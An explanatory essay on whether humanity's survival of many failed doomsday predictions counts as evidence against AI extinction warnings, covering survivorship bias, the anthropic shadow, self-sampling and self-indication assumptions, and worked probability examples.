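# Survivorship and observer selection in counting failed predictions of human extinction

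## The argument from failed doomsday predictions, and why its record contains only failures

An *extinction forecast* is a claim that all humans will die, either by some date or from some named cause. Preachers, novelists and scientists have made such forecasts, and in the 2020s a number of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers did too. Every forecast whose date has passed has been wrong. Critics of the AI warnings often cite these past failures, the *failure record*, and infer that the new warnings will also prove wrong. But the a record could only contain failures, because if a forecast had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. What we can still learn from the failure record is a question for probability theory and the philosophy of evidence, and careful people disagree about the answer.

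### Briggs and his critic

Briggs (2022) gave a short version of the argument in *The AI messiah*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. He asked readers to imagine a man who announces that God is coming, perhaps in 200 years or perhaps in 20. If people prepare, they will get heaven on earth. If they don't, everyone will die. Briggs thought most arguments for spending large sums on AI safety research had the same form. He pointed out that humanity has heard many such claims and that all of them have been wrong so far, and he gave such claims a weight very close to zero.

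A blogger replied to him on the same forum soon afterwards, accepting the list of failed predictions but denying that it should comfort anyone. People can only find themselves in a world that has not ended, the blogger argued, so they would see only failed predictions however dangerous the world was. The list therefore does not rule out that doomsday preachers are fairly good at predicting.

The argument became prominent again in September 2026, after two warnings from current and former staff of the AI company Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just left the company, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at better than 10 percent. Mueller's *Artificial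 Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) compares the new fears to H. G. Wells's announcement, around the end of the Second World War, that the end of all life was close and inescapable. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the writer recalled hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles, then fears of nuclear winter and climate change. He said he doubted the warnings about AI because none of the extinctions predicted during his lifetime had happened, though he added that his doubts were weakening. A columnist summarized the argument as "We're still here" in TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*

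### The steps of the argument

*Memetic Judo #1*, an online guide to answering people who dismiss AI risk, gives the argument a single premise, that predictions of human extinction have never been correct, and a single conclusion, that such claims are generally dubious. The guide calls this technically valid but weak. "Valid" is generous, since the argument is an induction and its premise does not force its conclusion. With the missing steps filled in, it runs like this:

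1. People have made many extinction forecasts, and not one has come true.
2. If no forecast of a certain kind has ever come true, forecasts of that kind are unreliable. *(The blogger's reply disputes this step.)*
3. The forecast that AI will kill everyone is a forecast of that kind.
4. So the forecast about AI is unreliable, and very probably false.

Step 2 is reasonable for racing tips. A tipster with two hundred losers and no winners is a bad tipster, because a good one would have picked some winners. But no forecaster of extinction, good or bad, would have a correct prediction to show. A cruder form of the argument hardly needs this reply. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a book on AI extinction, Scott Alexander complains about people who treat one failed prediction as proof that all predictions must fail, and who are baffled when reminded that others succeeded. Briggs's version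 claims less and is harder to answer.

Step 3 is also a problem because it depends on the choice of *reference set*, the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate for a new case. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of a car insurer, which estimates one driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and narrows the group if it knows the driver's age or type of car. Briggs took as his group all claims that a god-like being will soon arrive and bring either paradise or ruin. Commenters under his post objected that a different group, which contains some correct warnings, fits at least as well. It would include a physicist warning in 1942 that atomic weapons were on the way, or a doctor in January 2020 who wanted to lock down a province.

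AI as Normal Technology goes further and argues that extinction by AI has no usable reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but on this view none of them helps predict whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. The essay makes this argument against people who put numbers on AI doom. If the argument is right, it counts just as much against Briggs's base rate of nearly zero, which also relies on assuming that AI belongs with a group of past cases.

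### What the filter guarantees

Anyone alive today who sorts every extinction forecast ever made will find none that has been confirmed. Forecasts with past dates have failed, since the person sorting them is alive, and forecasts with future dates or no date are still pending. The result would be the same however skilled the forecasters were, and whether the yearly risk of extinction had been one in a billion or one in ten. Given that a human is there to look, the probability of finding no confirmed extinction forecast is 1 under every hypothesis about the forecasters.

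In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) make the same point about cosmic disasters. Every observer must find that their own species has survived so far. They write that even if something sterilized the average region of space every 10,000 years, observers would still find themselves on a planet that had so far escaped.

Anyone alive to check the record will find no correct predictions of human extinction, but this selection effect doesn't make the number of failed predictions large. That number can be large only if people make many predictions, so it still provides some information about how freely they make them.

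The warnings about AI are still pending for now, and some may never be resolved. Coxon's deadline is the end of the decade. Hubinger's forecast is harder to test, because a risk of slightly more than 10 percent leaves a chance of nearly 90 percent that everyone is fine in 2036, so an uneventful 2036 would not refute it. Mueller jokes that if people are still around in ten years, the alarmists will be free to announce that they were 90 percent right. He contrasts them with the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who left himself no such excuse when he declared in 1979 that the world was heading for a nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. Forecasts with no date are the hardest to test. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* asks by what year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent forecaster of extinction by AI, would admit that he had been wrong,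 and predicts that he never will. The demand for a date is fair, because the passage of time cannot show that an undated forecast has failed.

Published versions of the record also mix predictions of extinction with predictions of lesser disasters, much more than step 1 suggests. Mueller's list includes a British prime minister who expected the next war to wipe out European civilization, and the ambassador Joseph Grew, who was certain of a future war with the Soviet Union. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts mass starvation from overpopulation in the same series as nuclear war killing everyone. Plenty of people would have survived a Soviet war or a famine to record it, so the filter does not excuse failed predictions like these, and they count against the people who made them in the ordinary way.

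Even a forecast of complete human extinction could be recorded as correct in a few unusual cases. If a catastrophe killed all but a few thousand people, the survivors would say the forecaster had been right, although a forecast that *all* humans would die would strictly have failed. In a slow extinction, such as one caused by universal infertility, the last generation would have several decades to see the forecast coming true. A non-human observer might also complete the record afterwards, such as a visiting alien or, more plausibly when the forecast is about AI, a machine. These cases are of little use to a person in 2026, because the written record contains no near-extinction and they could not consult a record completed after humans were gone.

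### Survivorship bias and observer selection

People often call this problem *survivorship bias*, the error of treating cases that passed a filter as typical of all cases. *Memetic Judo #1* uses this label on the ground that humanity can only go extinct once. The label is close, but it suggests a remedy that does not exist here.

Mutual funds show how ordinary survivorship bias works. Fund companies close or merge their bad funds, so a table of the funds now on sale leaves out most of the losers. Suppose ten funds start the decade. Six survive, with an average return of 8 percent a year, and four average 2 percent and close. The table shows 8 percent, but a person who picked one of the ten at random should have expected 5.6 percent. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, a study by the fund company Dimensional, examined actively managed US stock funds from 1991 to mid-2020 and found that leaving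 out the closed and merged funds nearly doubled the share that seemed to beat expectations reliably.

Analysts can correct for survivorship bias in fund returns by counting every fund that existed at the start of the period, whether or not it lasted. The S&P scorecards that Swedroe describes in *How Survivorship Biases Happen* do this. The Investment Adviser Association's *Rethinking Survivorship Bias in Active/Passive Comparisons* (2021) says such adjustments had been standard practice for thirty years. Lists of foolish fears about new technology have the same bias, because, as *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* notes, they include only technologies that turned out to be safe. They can be corrected by adding the harmful ones, such as carcinogenic food additives.

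An *observer selection effect* is a limit on what anyone can observe that arises because an observer must exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, distinguishes it from selection by an instrument such as a fishing net or a mail survey. A net with a wide mesh misses small fish, but a biologist who suspects this can buy a finer one. A review of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* gives the example of the *Literary Digest*, whose telephone polling before the 1936 US election was biased against Roosevelt's supporters. Pollsters could have reached those voters by visiting them at home. Similarly, when an investment fund closes, its returns remain in a database and its investors are still alive to discuss them. But the cases missing from the record of failed extinction predictions are histories in which the person who would have counted them is dead, so no search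 of the archives can find them.

There is sometimes a way around this selection effect. To estimate how often natural disasters destroy planets, Tegmark and Bostrom looked at objects whose destruction would have left the Earth intact. None of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a blob of exotic matter in 4.6 billion years, so such events must be rare. This method fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and so arrive without warning. For vacuum decay, they used the date of the Earth's formation. If vacuum decay struck often, nearly all civilizations would arise on planets that formed early, before it reached them, but the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such disasters are at least 1.1 billion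 years apart on average.

They state that the bound does not apply in general to disasters that humans bring about through new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. To use the same method there, a researcher would need to count how many civilizations had died out in a sample of other technological civilizations, and nobody has such a sample.

### How a piece of evidence changes a probability

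In probability theory, evidence multiplies the odds of one hypothesis over another by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Suppose a village gets a new weather forecaster, and the villagers think she is equally likely to be good or poor. When a good forecaster predicts rain, it rains 90 percent of the time. When a poor one does, it rains 50 percent of the time. She predicts rain and the day stays dry, which had a probability of 10 percent if she is good and 50 percent if she is poor. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5 in favor of "poor", and the odds that she is poor go from even to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 percent. After a second failed forecast of rain, they are 25 to 1, or about 96 percent. The argument from failed predictions uses the same reasoning, which is sound in this case.

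Now suppose the villagers know her only from a notebook she keeps outdoors, where rain destroys the page for any day on which it falls. Every surviving page records a forecast of rain followed by a dry day, whether she is a good forecaster or a poor one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 and the odds stay even, so a villager would be wrong to call her a fraud because of what the pages contain.

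The villagers could still test the forecaster by comparing the number of forecasts she made with the number of readable pages. If they knew that she had forecast rain ten times and found all ten pages readable, they would have strong evidence against her, since a good forecaster would have lost about nine pages to rain. Counting the closed funds corrects for survivorship in the same way. Extinction differs because it would also kill everyone who could do the counting, as if the rain that spoiled a page also drowned the village. Philosophers dispute whether the villagers could then treat their own survival as evidence in its own right.

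### Two questions in one record

Step 4 conflated two conclusions, that the forecast about AI is unreliable and that it is probably false. A reader might use the record of failed predictions to judge how likely extinction is or how far to trust the people who forecast it, but answering one question doesn't settle the other. Someone who picks dates for the apocalypse at random deserves no trust, yet the risk of extinction may still be high. A forecaster who gives extinction a 1 percent chance each decade may be exactly right and see nothing happen for centuries.

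Mueller draws two conclusions from the same material within a few paragraphs. Because Morgenthau's war never came, he concludes that the international system was quite stable, which is a claim about how much danger there was. He also describes alarmists who moved on from the Cold War to Japan, then to China, terrorism and AI, which is a claim about their habits. Evidence about those habits is not by itself evidence about the danger. Tegmark and Bostrom's upper bound on the rate of natural sterilization, by contrast, is about the danger and does not depend on anyone's forecasts.

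Critics can also judge forecasters by their reasoning instead of counting their misses. Michael Vermeer, a Rand Corporation researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times, calls predictions of extinction by AI "prophecies" because every one of them depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. His objection would be equally strong or weak if nobody had ever predicted the end of the world before.

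Briggs later said that he should have kept two ideas further apart. He was as convinced as ever that messianic claims about AI are very likely wrong. But he now thought that people might make them because they come from cultures shaped by the Abrahamic religions and use a familiar story to express their hopes and fears about AI. He warned that doubting the story was no reason to be complacent about the technology.

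## Whether our survival is evidence against extinction forecasts

We might be able to tell good forecasters of extinction from bad ones by the length of the failure record, but not by its contents. Surviving a hundred extinction forecasts would be very surprising if the forecasters were any good. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether survivors are entitled to be surprised by their own survival. If they are, a long list of failures is strong evidence against the forecasters as a group. Otherwise, Briggs's list should not change anyone's mind.

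### A hundred failed forecasts, counted two ways

Suppose a correct extinction forecast leaves nobody alive. The calculation is different for hazards that kill everyone only some of the time. Suppose also that the dates of n such forecasts have passed, and each forecast had the same chance h of being right, independently of the others. Each forecast fails with probability 1 − h, so all of them fail with probability (1 − h)ⁿ.

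Suppose there were 100 forecasts of extinction. If each had a 5 percent chance of being right, the probability that humanity would survive all of them would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, it would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 153 to 1 in favor of the 0.1 percent hypothesis. A survivor who began with even odds between the two hypotheses should now give the 5 percent hypothesis a probability of about 0.65 percent.

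If she takes her survival as given, the likelihood of a hundred failed predictions is 1 for every value of h. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 1, and her probability that h is 5 percent stays at 50 percent. The same would be true of a hypothesis that h is 50 percent, even though the chance of surviving a hundred dangers of that size is about one in 10³⁰.

Researchers face the same choice when they estimate natural risks. Thomas (2024), in the Oxford working paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, discusses a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall of humanity's annual risk of extinction from natural causes. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. But the three researchers worried that a species might need a very long time to produce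 anyone able to study its past. If it needs 200,000 years, everyone who asks the question will find that their species has survived at least that long, however high the risk. In the extreme version of their corrected calculation, where humans have only just reached that point, both risks explain our survival equally well.

### The net with wide holes

The usual argument for taking our survival as given relies on a story that the astronomer Arthur Eddington told in 1939, about a net that cannot catch small fish. In the version in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the net brings up a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. The catch would have been the same whether the pond held many minnows or none, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the net had picked fish at random, the same catch would have been good evidence that the pond held few small fish.

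The philosopher Elliott Sober treats fishing and the "fine-tuning" of physics as examples of the same effect. Fine-tuning is the observation that the constants of nature have values that permit life, which some people think is evidence of a designer. Sober disagrees, because nobody could have observed constants that ruled out observers.

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to disasters. They introduced the term *anthropic shadow* for past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have prevented observers from existing. People also use the term for the bias this is said to cause. Thomas quotes them as concluding that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity. The blogger who answered Briggs relied on this view.

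Thomas thinks the fishing story misleads people. His angler, Sarah, has a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Once she knows the size of the holes, the length of the fish she catches is no further evidence about whether the pond contains small fish. The size of the holes usually isn't evidence either, because the person who made the net had never seen the pond. But if Sarah knows that someone carefully designed the net to catch every fish in this pond, the wide holes are good evidence that it contains no small fish.

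Sarah could not have caught a small fish with either net, yet she learns nothing about small fish in one case and a lot in the other. So the fact that she could not have had a different catch does not settle how much she can learn from her catch. The net misleads her only if its hole size is unrelated to the fish.

Thomas makes the same point with an example about diet. David looks for ten centenarians who eat Mediterranean food and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he looked only for centenarians and would probably have found some even if the food were bad for the heart. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had lived to a hundred, he would have had strong evidence that the diet was healthy.

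Human survival through a hundred extinction forecasts seems to be evidence in itself that such forecasts are rarely right. If they were often right, people would be much less likely to have survived to the hundredth than if they were nearly always wrong. A defender of the anthropic shadow will reply that survivors are not entitled to treat their own existence as something that might have turned out otherwise.

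### The prisoner and the firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie told a story that makes this reply look odd. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, rather than decide that his survival needs no explanation because he would not be there to wonder about it otherwise.

Made-up numbers can illustrate how strong this suspicion should be. Suppose a marksman trying to kill someone misses one time in ten. If all fifty marksmen were trying, the chance that they would all miss is one in 10⁵⁰. If they had agreed to miss, it is close to 1. A prisoner who had put the odds against such an agreement at a million to one should now be almost certain of it. But if he takes his survival as given, the likelihood ratio is 1, and he should still put the odds against an agreement at a million to one.

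Sober had accepted that an observer selection effect was at work in everyday cases like this. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replied that this would force him to reject inferences that are plainly correct. Weisberg attributes the mistake to confusion about which facts to treat as background when working out a likelihood. If the prisoner treats "I am alive" as background, he assumes the fact he wants to explain.

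In a 2009 article, Sober took the constants of physics to be fixed for the whole life of the universe. But he conceded that if chance could flip them from moment to moment between values that permit life and values that don't, design would arguably explain what we observe better than chance would. The prisoner is in a similar position, because he was alive before the marksmen fired and could have wondered whether he would be alive a minute later. Anyone who heard an extinction forecast and then lived past its date could have wondered the same thing.

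This leaves the forecasts that expired before a person was born. Suppose that a nuclear war in 1962 would have killed everyone. A woman of ninety who remembers the Cuban missile crisis can count it as a danger she survived. Her granddaughter, born in 2000, was never alive while the crisis could still have gone wrong. If only the grandmother may count it, the two have to disagree about how dangerous the crisis was, even if they accept all the same facts. It would be strange if a person's date of birth made that difference.

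### Jack and Jill

Thomas argues that survival can be evidence that the risk of extinction is low. He imagines an Earth with one inhabitant in each generation, where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation begins. In one version, every eruption ends life on Earth. Jack is the nth inhabitant, for some large n. He doesn't know how likely eruptions are, but he can be sure that there has never been one. Thomas says Jack should conclude that the chance of an eruption is close to zero, just as he would conclude that a coin hardly ever lands heads if he had seen a thousand tails in a row.

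In a thought experiment, Mars has a series of inhabitants parallel to Earth's but faces no risk of extinction. Jill, the nth Martian, learns all about Earth. She would have survived an eruption on Earth and known about it, so the anthropic shadow cannot affect her. She sees that Earth has gone n generations without an eruption and concludes that eruptions there must be rare, and most people will agree with her.

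Thomas then lets Jack and Jill pool what they know. Both know how eruptions work and the history of the universe up to the present. They know that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill is the nth Martian, and each knows "I am either Jack or Jill." The only relevant thing Jack knows that Jill does not is "I am Jack." That fact could change his estimate of the danger only if it were more probable at some eruption rates than at others. But whatever the rate, the facts they share leave only two possibilities, that he is Jack or that he is Jill, and the natural view is that these are equally likely. "I am Jack" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Since Jill should think eruptions are rare, so should Jack.

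Thomas denies that Jack could have inferred from his own existence, without looking, that there were no eruptions. Jack has to learn that there is an nth Earthling, and Jill learns the same thing in the same way. Before Jack knew who he was, he might have turned out to be Jill. On this view, what a person ought to believe depends on the evidence she has, even if she could not easily have had any other.

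The same argument works for the grandmother and granddaughter, who share all their evidence about 1962 except who they are. It also restores the estimate by Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues. Thomas points out that biology and geology show that humans needed a long time to produce scientists. Since scientists exist now, this implies a long safe period in the past, which is good evidence that extinction is rare. When he includes all of this evidence in the calculation, he again gets the ratio of a million to one.

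Thomas makes a similar complaint about Tegmark and Bostrom, who used the date of the Earth's formation because they thought survival could not be used as evidence. Their method puts cosmic disasters such as vacuum decay at least 2.5 billion years apart on average, at 95 percent confidence. Thomas gets 4.5 billion years from only the fact that none has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang.

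In Thomas's story, Jill did not choose Earth for its survivors. If she had searched a thousand planets with the same unknown eruption rate for one that was still inhabited, she would be like David looking for centenarians, and she would learn little about the rate from the survival of the planet she found. Whether Jack should think of himself as the result of such a search depends on some general assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence.

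### What to decide before the danger starts

A person can avoid some of those assumptions by asking which way of reasoning she would choose in advance. King does this in *Anthropically Blind*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, with a deadly coin. The coin's sides are marked "zero" and "one", and the player dies if it lands on one. She thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land only on zero. Before each flip she states the probability of a one, and a friend gets more cookies the more accurate she is, whether or not she survives the flip. The number of cookies follows a *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading forecasts under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score.

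Suppose the coin has landed on zero seven times in a row. If the player takes her survival as given, she learns nothing about the coin and still thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is fair, and so a 25 percent chance that the next flip will kill her. If she treats her survival as evidence, the odds against a fair coin become 128 to 1, because a fair coin has only a 1 in 128 chance of landing on zero seven times in a row. The chance that the next flip will kill her is then 1 in 258, or about 0.4 percent.

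King asks which number she would choose if she had to write down her forecasts before the first flip. At that point she can't yet take her survival as given. She wants her friend to do well across all the ways the game could go, so she would choose 1 in 258, which gives the highest expected score. Choosing 25 percent would lose her friend about 30 points on that round alone, out of the 1,000 that a perfect forecast earns. King concludes that a person who believed in the anthropic shadow would, on reflection, decide in advance not to use it.

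A commenter objected that information about survival cannot teach survivors much, because only they can use it. The commenter imagined two rounds of Russian roulette with a revolver that holds one bullet in an unknown number of chambers. King pointed out that surviving the first round shows that the gun has more than one chamber, and the commenter agreed but said that it showed nothing more. Surviving is also evidence that the gun has many chambers rather than few. A person who spins the cylinder and fires once survives nine times out of ten with a ten-chamber gun and half the time with a two-chamber gun, so surviving favors the ten-chamber gun by 1.8 to 1.

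Will Howard raised another objection in response to Rose (2024), a forum post that invited discussion of Thomas's argument and shares the paper's title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He described a game in which someone draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and the player dies if a ball is red. After many rounds, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent chance of death. Every player who gets that far has seen only green balls, so if they all count their survival as evidence, they will choose another draw even when a fifth of the balls are red. Howard thought players could predict this bias and would do better to keep their original estimate of the danger. He then simulated the game, found that counting survival as evidence gave the best results, and withdrew the objection.

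Suppose that in a thousand worlds each of the hundred forecasts has a 5 percent chance of being right, and that in another thousand each has a 0.1 percent chance. About six worlds of the first kind survive, and about 905 of the second. If the people in all 911 surviving worlds conclude that the forecasters are nearly always wrong, they are right in 905 worlds and badly mistaken in six. The people in those six worlds have no way of knowing that they are the exceptions.

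King admits that, strictly speaking, his argument does not cover the Cold War, because he was born after it and nobody can choose a policy before being born. He thinks it would be very odd for the rules to have changed when he was born. Jack and Jill give a better reason to think they didn't.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

The general assumptions that Thomas's critics have in mind concern a person who knows that she exists but has not yet taken into account who she is. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) defines the *self-sampling assumption* as the idea that a person should reason as if she were randomly chosen from all the observers in a suitable group, called a reference class. Philosophers disagree about who belongs in this group. The *self-indication assumption* is that a person should take her own existence as a reason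 to believe that there are more observers, so a possible world with twice as many observers as another gets twice the weight.

The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions can give very different answers. In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, Taylor supposes that either a billion or a trillion humans will ever live, and that both totals are equally likely at first. A woman then learns that she is human number 45,639,104. Under the self-sampling assumption, her chance of having that number is one in a billion if the total is a billion and one in a trillion if it is a trillion. She should therefore favor the smaller total by a thousand to one, which means that humanity will probably die out fairly soon. The self-indication assumption cancels this *doomsday argument* because under it she starts out favoring the larger total by a thousand to one. But it also requires her to consider universes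 with more people more likely before she has observed anything about them.

Taylor shows that the self-sampling assumption need not support the anthropic shadow, even though it leads to gloomy predictions about the future. In Taylor's example, a billion people live before the Cold War and a billion after it, unless the war kills everyone. The chance of that is either 99 percent or 10 percent. Someone who finds herself alive afterwards should favor the lower figure by 90 to 1 under both the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. Under self-indication, she already leans toward the lower figure before considering her survival, because more people would live in the safer world, so her survival shifts the odds less.

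The assumptions come apart if there are many inhabited planets that all face the same level of danger. To see how far apart, go back to the hundred forecasts and suppose that each planet has one generation before them and, if it survives, one equally large generation afterwards. A survivor starts with even odds between 5 percent and 0.1 percent, before she applies either assumption. She ends up here:

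| Assumption | Odds favoring 0.1% over 5% | Final probability of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 153 to 1 | 0.65% |
| Self-sampling, one inhabited planet | 153 to 1 | 0.65% |
| Self-sampling, many planets, everyone in the group | 81 to 1 | 1.2% |
| Self-sampling, many planets, only people who outlived the forecasts in the group | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The 81 comes from counting the people who lived before the forecasts. At 5 percent, only about 0.59 percent of all observers live afterwards, while at 0.1 percent about 47.5 percent do, which is roughly 81 times as many. The 1 to 1 in the last row comes from leaving those earlier people out. Among a very large number of planets, some will survive even the worse danger, so on either hypothesis the group has members, and all of them live on planets that survived. A survivor is then in the same position as Sarah with her ordinary net.

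The anthropic shadow therefore exists in full if there are many inhabited planets and if people compare themselves only with others who have outlived the same dangers. Crisford identified these two conditions in *Against Anthropic Shadow* and found the second much harder to accept. Bostrom himself has argued that people should take this kind of conclusion seriously only if it holds for different choices of comparison group, and he rejected the doomsday argument because it doesn't. The anthropic shadow fails this test too, because it depends on which group people compare themselves with.

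Lukas Finnveden, a commenter under Rose's post, worked through a case with two planets, where the annual risk of extinction is either 50 percent or 10 percent and one planet has survived its first year. Self-indication gives the higher risk a probability of 35.7 percent, the same as ordinary probability gives if these puzzles are ignored. Self-sampling, with everyone in the group, gives 38.5 percent. The gap grows with more planets, but Finnveden thought it would never get very large unless people picked a group that changed with time, which he called "pretty wild". Another commenter, Trammell, said that nobody seemed to have argued for a principle that would produce the full shadow.

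Scott Alexander raised a harder problem in the same discussion. Most planets cannot support life, but people live on one that can, and they surely should not conclude from this that most planets are pleasant places. He asked why they should then conclude anything from having escaped disaster. Trammell answered that they should draw conclusions about their own planet, which is the one people want extinction forecasts for. The Earth's long history of life becomes better evidence that the Earth is safe as the years go by, even though it does not show that other planets are.

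Not everyone accepts that these assumptions are needed. Thomas holds that in ordinary situations people should match their beliefs to known chances, and that the odds they give a coin toss should not depend on how many people will exist as a result. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that observers are not special here, since the same reasoning applies to any set of things when it is uncertain how they were selected. These disputes are unresolved, and the doomsday argument is still debated. But the anthropic shadow needs a stranger assumption than its critics do, and a person who has outlived a hundred extinction forecasts should probably count this against the people who made them. The full 153 to 1 would be justified if the hundred forecasts had been independent.

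### Forecasts that are not separate trials

There were far fewer separate tests than forecasts. If a hundred preachers announce that the world will end on the same day, that day tests all their forecasts at once. Surviving it favors the 0.1 percent hypothesis over the 5 percent hypothesis by only 1.05 to 1, so a person who began with even odds would still give the 5 percent hypothesis a probability of about 49 percent. If the hundred forecasts are spread evenly over ten dates, surviving all ten favors the 0.1 percent hypothesis by 1.65 to 1, and the probability of the 5 percent hypothesis falls to about 38 percent.

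Forecasts for different dates are not necessarily independent either, since many of them can come from a small number of ideas. Someone who predicts a final nuclear war every year for thirty years may be repeating a single theory about how governments behave. If each of the thirty forecasts had an independent 5 percent chance of being right, the chance of all thirty failing would be about 21 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is right and the war comes in one of those years, and otherwise it never comes, the chance of all thirty failing is 95 percent.

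The calculation also gives every forecaster the same chance of being right. Suppose instead that ninety-nine of the hundred forecasts were worthless and one, from somebody who understood a real danger, had a 50 percent chance of being right. Humanity would then have had an even chance of outliving all hundred, so the failure record favors the hypothesis that every forecast was worthless over this one by only 2 to 1. People who take the warnings about AI seriously usually believe something like this. They think that one group of forecasters is unlike the rest, not that doomsday preachers are right 5 percent of the time, and the number of failed preachers is weak evidence about whether that group is different.

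Even if the forecasts were a hundred separate trials with equal chances, their failure would not justify Briggs's figure of nearly zero. If each forecast had a 3 percent chance of being right, humanity would still survive all hundred about one time in twenty. A hundred failures also barely distinguish a 0.1 percent chance from no chance, since they are only about 1.1 times as likely if there is no chance. If someone started out thinking every value of h equally likely, Laplace's formula would put the chance that the next forecast is right at 1 in 102, which is rather high for human extinction. To get a much lower figure, a person would have to start with a low estimate and have some reason for it besides the failure record.

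### Dangers nobody has faced yet

Survivors learn about the dangers they went through. Thomas considers supervolcanoes and asteroids, which have threatened life on Earth for as long as it has existed. He notes at the start of his paper that there is little evidence about catastrophes that would come from new technology.

Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. King discusses a hypothetical case in which it broke down every time anyone tried to switch it on. A believer in the anthropic shadow might take a long run of breakdowns as a sign that the collider was deadly, because if it were, only the worlds where it broke down would have people left in them. King rightly rejects this. A faulty cable is just as probable in a deadly collider as in a harmless one, so the breakdowns have a likelihood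 ratio of 1. This also means that survivors could not have used the breakdowns to show that the collider was safe, since it had never run.

A commenter under King's post suggested a version of the coin game that fits such cases. The players die only if several coins all land on 1, and one of the coins is hidden from them. As long as a visible coin keeps landing on 0, they survive and learn nothing about the hidden coin. For a warning about future AI, the visible coin is whether anyone builds the machine it describes, and the hidden coin is whether that machine would kill everyone. Suppose one person puts the probability that it would at 50 percent and another at 0.1 percent. Both expect to survive a year in which the machine does not exist, so another such year gives neither a reason to change their estimate. If somebody built and ran the machine and everyone lived, the evidence would favor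 the second person's estimate by about 2 to 1.

Our survival alongside weaker AI systems is evidence about those systems, and about a stronger one only to the extent that it would behave the same way. The record of failed predictions can still lower a person's confidence in a forecast about AI, but only by affecting how reliable she thinks the forecasters are. She can carry over a low value of h if she thinks AI researchers arrive at their warnings much as the preachers did. Otherwise, the fact that a hundred of the preachers' dates passed safely is almost no evidence about whether the researchers are right.

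## How the filter weakens as disasters become less deadly

People can record a correct forecast of a famine or a world war, but nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction. Some disasters fall in between, such as a huge volcanic eruption, which might kill everyone or might leave survivors. Anyone who studies the history of such eruptions descends from people who survived any that occurred, and should therefore expect to find fewer of them than the true rate would suggest. A simple formula gives the size of this shortfall, which almost disappears when a disaster is very likely to leave people alive.

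### What survivors should expect to find

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) derived the formula from a model of a single eruption. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) used the same model to argue that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur. In each period of the model, a catastrophe happens with probability p. Observers survive it with probability q, and if they don't, nobody remains to look back.

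In the paper's example, the chance of a catastrophe (p) is 0.5 and the chance of surviving one (q) is 0.1. Of 1,000 inhabited planets, 500 have a catastrophe during one period, and inhabitants survive on 50 of them. The other 500 have no catastrophe. At the end, 550 planets still have inhabitants, and only 50 of these, or one in eleven, have had a catastrophe. The survivors therefore find a rate of about 9 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent, or 5.5 times as high.

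More generally, a planet still has inhabitants at the end of a period with probability 1 − p + pq. The 1 − p is the chance of no catastrophe, and the pq is the chance of a catastrophe that observers survive. The frequency that survivors should expect to find, p₀, is the share of inhabited planets that have been through a catastrophe:

p₀ = pq / (1 − p + pq)

Dividing p by p₀ gives the gap between the true frequency and the one survivors should expect to find:

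p / p₀ = (1 − p + pq) / q

Here is the gap for several values of q, first for a true rate of 50 percent and then for a very rare disaster, where the gap is close to 1/q.

| Chance that observers survive (q) | Rate survivors find if the true rate is 50% | Gap at p = 0.5 | Gap for a very rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 50.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 1.5 | 2 |
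| 0.9 | 47.4% | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 49.7% | 1.005 | 1.01 |

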